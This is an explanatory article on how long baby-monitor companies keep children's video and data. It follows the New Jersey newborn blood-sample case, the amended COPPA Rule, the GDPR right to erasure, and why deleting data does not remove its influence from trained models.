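Nanit's *Our privacy policy*, a short page for customers on its website, says that the company stores no data after a customer closes an account, and that parents can choose how long their videos stay in its cloud. The promise to store no data applies only once the account is closed, and parents who put the camera away may never close theirs.

Nanit's formal terms have been looser. Its *Privacy Policy* (2022) allowed it to keep personal information for as long as a customer used the service, or as long as it needed the information for other purposes, including audits and "legitimate business purposes". The policy also allowed Nanit to use the information to develop new products. Nanit may have replaced that policy since, so parents should check the current one before relying on the shorter page.

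Owlet makes the Dream Sock. The retention section of its *Privacy Policy* (2026) sets no fixed period for keeping information. Owlet keeps it "for as long as necessary" for its services, stated purposes and legal obligations, then deletes, de-identifies or aggregates it. The stated purposes include training AI models. When a parent deletes an account, Owlet removes the user ID from its active systems but may keep some information for legal, security or operational reasons. It may also transfer customers' data to a buyer if it sells the business or goes bankrupt.

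De-identifying data works better for some records than for others. A table of heart rates without names may reveal little about any one baby, but a video without names still shows the baby's face and bedroom, and sometimes the parents.

These archives may soon cover much more of childhood. Schneier (2026), in *Spyware for Babies*, quotes a New York Times report that Nanit has raised $50 million to expand its use of AI. The company wants to track speech, language and motor skills, and to keep its cameras in children's bedrooms into early adolescence. If Nell's camera stayed until she was 12, the company could have recordings of her talking to friends and arguing with her parents. At 18, she would be far more likely to mind those than video of herself asleep as a baby.

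### New Jersey's newborn blood samples

Old records can also be used for purposes nobody mentioned at the start. In New Jersey, hospitals take a few drops of blood from every newborn so the state can test for serious diseases. The tests are soon over, but the state kept the leftover blood for 23 years, according to the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents parents who sued over the practice.

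Trellis' *Judge Dismisses Parents’ Constitutional Challenge to New Jersey’s Retention of Newborn Blood* reports that the lawsuit followed the discovery in 2022 that state police had used a baby's stored blood sample to help charge the child's father with a crime. The blood had been taken years earlier for a health check.

The parents sued in 2023, arguing that keeping the blood without a warrant or informed consent was unconstitutional. They wanted to represent everyone born in the state since November 2000 whose blood the program had kept without parental consent, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lovaglio v. Baston*. The oldest of these people were already adults.

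New Jersey shortened how long it keeps samples while *Lovaglio v. Baston* was under way. The ruling summarises the parents' account of the change. In June 2024 the health department announced that it would keep samples for two years after a negative test and ten years after a positive one. That November it began destroying leftover samples from children older than two, but it still did not ask parents for consent.

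The parents did less well in court, where Judge Georgette Castner ruled in August 2025 that they had not shown a legal right to possess the samples. She also noted that New Jersey's law on consent to genetic testing excludes newborn screening. Several parents tried again two months later (DiFilippo, *Parents renew challenge of NJ’s practice of storing baby blood spots*, 2025). Their lawyers described the August ruling as only a partial dismissal (Institute for Justice, *New Jersey Parents File Amended Complaint*, 2025). In a similar case, a federal appeals court upheld Michigan's program, which stores samples and uses them for research (Bloomberg Law, *Michigan’s Baby Blood Testing System Legal, Sixth Circuit Says*, 2025).

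A short retention period therefore protected most New Jersey children before any court recognised a right to that protection. Police cannot obtain a sample that the state has destroyed, whatever the rules on warrants. The example is only a partial guide to nursery video, because blood identifies a person and her relatives for life, and the state collects it from everyone. But video can also be evidence, for instance in a custody dispute, and Owlet's policy allows the company to disclose information in response to a subpoena or a warrant.

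### The amended COPPA Rule

The United States has recently tightened its limits on keeping children's data. The Federal Trade Commission (2025), or FTC, published amendments to the COPPA Rule on 22 April 2025 and gave companies a year to comply with most of them. For data that a company collects online from a child under 13, the Rule now sets these requirements:

- The company may keep the data only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which it collected them, and must then delete them.
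- It may not keep them indefinitely.
- It needs a written policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deletion. The policy has to appear in its online privacy notice.
- It needs separate parental consent before it discloses the data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC says that disclosure for training AI is not integral.

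The first requirement is older than the amendments. Federal Trade Commission guidance from 2018 already told companies to delete a child's data once they no longer needed it, for example after a parent let a subscription lapse. The timeframe is the more useful addition, because parents can check whether a company has stated one. In *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices*, Newby, Razmazma and colleagues advise companies that "for as long as necessary" is no longer good enough.

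Some companies had asked for exceptions so they could indefinitely keep game scores and purchases, or data from products with lifetime subscriptions. The FTC refused, but it allowed companies with a business reason to keep data for a stated period after a child last used the service.

#### Gaps in the Rule

A company can still keep data for a long time. The FTC originally proposed to ban keeping data for any "secondary purpose", but dropped those words because companies may list several purposes from the start, including improving the product. The Rule also sets no maximum period. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson pointed out that the Rule does not define "indefinite", so a company could promise to delete data after 200 years.

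A company needs the separate consent for AI training only when it discloses children's data to someone else. To train its own model on the data, it needs only the ordinary parental consent, as long as it has told parents about this purpose. Data Protection Report (2025), a law firm's blog, adds that the FTC did not explain what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after the data have been used to train a model.

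It is also unclear whether the Rule covers baby monitors. It applies to services that are directed to children or whose operators actually know they are collecting data from a child. Under FTC guidance, it does not cover information about children that their parents supply. Nell's parents typed in her name and date of birth, but the camera filmed her directly. Owlet says its websites are for a general audience and not intended for children under 13. The Rule much more clearly covers a tutoring app for 9-year-olds than a camera that parents buy for themselves.

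#### What happens at 13

The amended Rule does not require a company to delete a child's data when she turns 13. The Rule does not cover data the company collects from then on, but it probably still covers the older data, because its retention limit applies to information "collected online from a child", and Nell was a child when the company collected it. Ferguson assumed the same reading in his main objection, which was that adults might be surprised to find that a company had deleted their childhood emails and photographs.

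COPPA lets parents demand deletion of a child's data, but it doesn't give the child that right. At 18 Nell could complain to the FTC that a company had kept her data too long, but she would need some other law to make the company erase it. Several states, including California, give residents a right to request deletion.

Ferguson's worry is reasonable, since Nell might want the video of her first steps. The company could address this worry by offering the family a copy before deleting its own. When Nell is 13, the company could also ask her what to keep.

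#### Enforcement since the deadline

The FTC began enforcing the amended Rule on 22 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids’ Privacy Update* (2026)). The largest COPPA case since then is about older conduct. In August the Justice Department (2026) announced a $400 million settlement with TikTok over a 2024 complaint. The settlement would have cancelled a previous one with TikTok from 2019, but a federal judge rejected the deal a month later (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026)).

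Two other recent cases did not test the new retention terms either. Disney agreed to pay $10 million for mislabelling children's videos on YouTube, and a court approved the order around the start of 2026 (National Law Review's *Court Approves Order Requiring Disney to Pay $10MM* (2026)). The robot toy maker Apitor accepted a proposed settlement in September 2025 after a third party's software collected children's locations without parental consent. According to Mondaq, Apitor had to delete the data it had obtained unlawfully unless it corrected the violation.

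Earlier cases show more clearly what the FTC considers too long. It objected when Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, kept data for three years even if the child had stopped using the app. Data Protection Report expects few audits and notes that regulators have tended to fine companies for keeping too much data only after a security breach. Digi's forgotten database was discovered in a similar way. A company that stores old nursery video securely may therefore never have to justify keeping it.

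The retention rules may also change again. In *FTC Announces COPPA Policy Enforcement Statement, Forthcoming Rule Review* (2026), a law firm reported that the FTC planned another review of the COPPA Rule, mainly to deal with age verification. Ferguson has called the ban on indefinite retention "poorly conceived", so the FTC could reconsider that ban too.

### Storage limitation and the right to erasure

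European law gives Nell herself more power. The storage limitation rule that Digi broke, Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, sets no fixed period, so a company has to choose one and be able to justify it. Breathing-alert software needs each frame of video for seconds. An engineer investigating false alarms might need certain clips for a few weeks. Neither purpose justifies keeping the video until Nell is 18.

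If the company has it anyway, she can use Article 17, the right to erasure. She would write to the company, prove who she is and ask it to delete her data. The company normally has a month to respond, with up to two more for complicated requests. It has to comply if any of several grounds applies, such as these:

- It no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them.
- It relied on consent, someone entitled to withdraw that consent has done so, and it has no other legal ground.
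- She objects, and it has no overriding legitimate reason to continue.
- It used the data unlawfully.

Recital 65 says that the right matters particularly to people who consented as children without fully understanding the risks, and that they can still use it as adults. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to Nell, whose parents decided for her. But she would do better to rely on the first ground, because then she would not have to show who had consented to what.

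#### Limits of the right

Nell first has to know that the video exists. Her parents opened the account when she was 4 months old, and the company has no reason to write to her when she grows up. She may also struggle to prove that she is the baby in the video. Owlet accepts account deletion requests only from the account holder or someone legally authorised to act for that person, which protects families from strangers but does not suit a grown-up child. An EU company would have to consider her request for her own data, whoever held the account.

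Nell's parents may also want to keep the recordings. If they still pay the company to store family videos, the company can argue that it needs the data for that service. Nell would then have to object, and someone would have to weigh her privacy against her parents' wish to keep the recordings. Keeping a few birthday clips would be easier to defend than keeping recordings of every night of her infancy.

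Article 17 also lets a company refuse erasure if it needs the data for a legal claim or to meet a legal obligation. It can keep data for research if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, but erasing one baby's data should rarely do that. If the company has passed the video on, Article 19 requires it to tell the recipients about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. None of this applies to the clips on her parents' phones, which the household exemption normally covers.

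### Why deleting a video does not change a model

One person's data is easy to remove from some systems. Suppose a company stores only the average sleep of 1,000 babies, which is 9 hours a night, and Nell slept 7. To remove her data, the company subtracts 7 from the total of 9,000 and divides by 999. The new average is 9.002 hours, exactly what the company would have found without her.

A neural network, the kind of model that analyses video, offers no such subtraction. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. During training, software shows it a few clips at a time, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them:

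**new weights = old weights − step size × gradient**

After training, the model can run without the clips, so erasing Nell's video doesn't change its weights. The company also can't simply reverse the steps that used her video, because it calculated each later step from weights that her video had already altered. Her influence is therefore mixed into what the model learned from everyone else.

How much this matters depends on the model. A model that outputs only whether a baby is breathing, and was trained on data from a million babies, probably reveals almost nothing about Nell. A model that generates video could reveal more. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues recovered close copies of about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after concentrating on images that appeared many times in its training data. Eight months of footage of one baby in one crib is also repetitive,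 so a video model trained on it might reproduce parts of it.

She may still object to a harmless model because a company is making money from records of her infancy. Her objection is about consent, so better privacy technology would not resolve it.

#### What regulators have ordered

The FTC has sometimes made companies destroy models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete users' photos when they deactivated their accounts but had kept the photos. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' images. In 2022 the FTC required Kurbo and its owner, WW, to destroy algorithms built with data they had unlawfully collected from children.

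The case closest to Nell's involved Ring, Amazon's home camera company. The FTC alleged that Ring had let staff view customers' private videos, some from bedrooms, and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. Under the 2023 settlement, Ring had to delete models and other products derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

These orders responded to unlawful conduct, so they do not establish that a company must destroy a model because one person later asks the company to erase lawfully obtained data. Destroying the model could also hurt other families who rely on it for alerts.

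European regulators have a wider range of options. In an opinion of December 2024, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, a company has to show that the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. If a company developed the model unlawfully, a regulator can fine the company, order it to erase part of the training data or, in serious cases, order it to erase the model. Before ordering a company to erase a model, a sensible regulator would check how much personal data the model reveals.

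#### What unlearning can show

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The surest method is to train a new model from scratch without Nell's video. This removes the video's influence completely, but retraining for every request would be expensive.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact method that takes less computation in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The company divides its data into, say, 20 groups, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If all of Nell's video is in one group, the company has to retrain only that group's model. The method saves less computation as requests accumulate. If 20 people chosen at random ask for deletion together, their data will fall into about 13 of the 20 groups on average (20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰)). Smaller groups can also make the models less accurate, and the company has to adopt the method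 before training.

Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. One formal standard compares the adjusted model with one trained without Nell. Training involves chance, so each procedure can produce many possible models. For any set *S* of them, the standard requires:

**P(adjusted model is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in *S*) + δ**

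The same must also hold when the two models are swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell the procedures apart. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely under one than under the other. Researchers can prove such guarantees for some simple models, but rarely for large neural networks, so most methods rely on tests.

Tests on language models have been discouraging. In 2024, Shi and colleagues examined eight methods for removing data from trained models. Most reduced a model's ability to repeat the deleted text, but only one avoided serious leaks about what was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found the same year that models still had, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. The figure rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models to save memory, as companies often do. These results may not apply to video models,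 and newer methods may do better, but passing a test rules out only the kinds of leak it checks for.

In 2026, a company that has retrained its model can show Nell's family a record of which data it used. A company that has only adjusted the model can usually offer test results, which it should not describe as proof that her data are gone.

A deletion date for models would avoid much of the difficulty. Companies replace their models from time to time anyway, so the camera company could leave erased videos out of the next version and retire the old one within a year. It would have to train the new version from scratch, because starting from the old model's weights would carry Nell's influence forward. It would also have to update the cameras already in people's homes and require business customers to stop using the old version.
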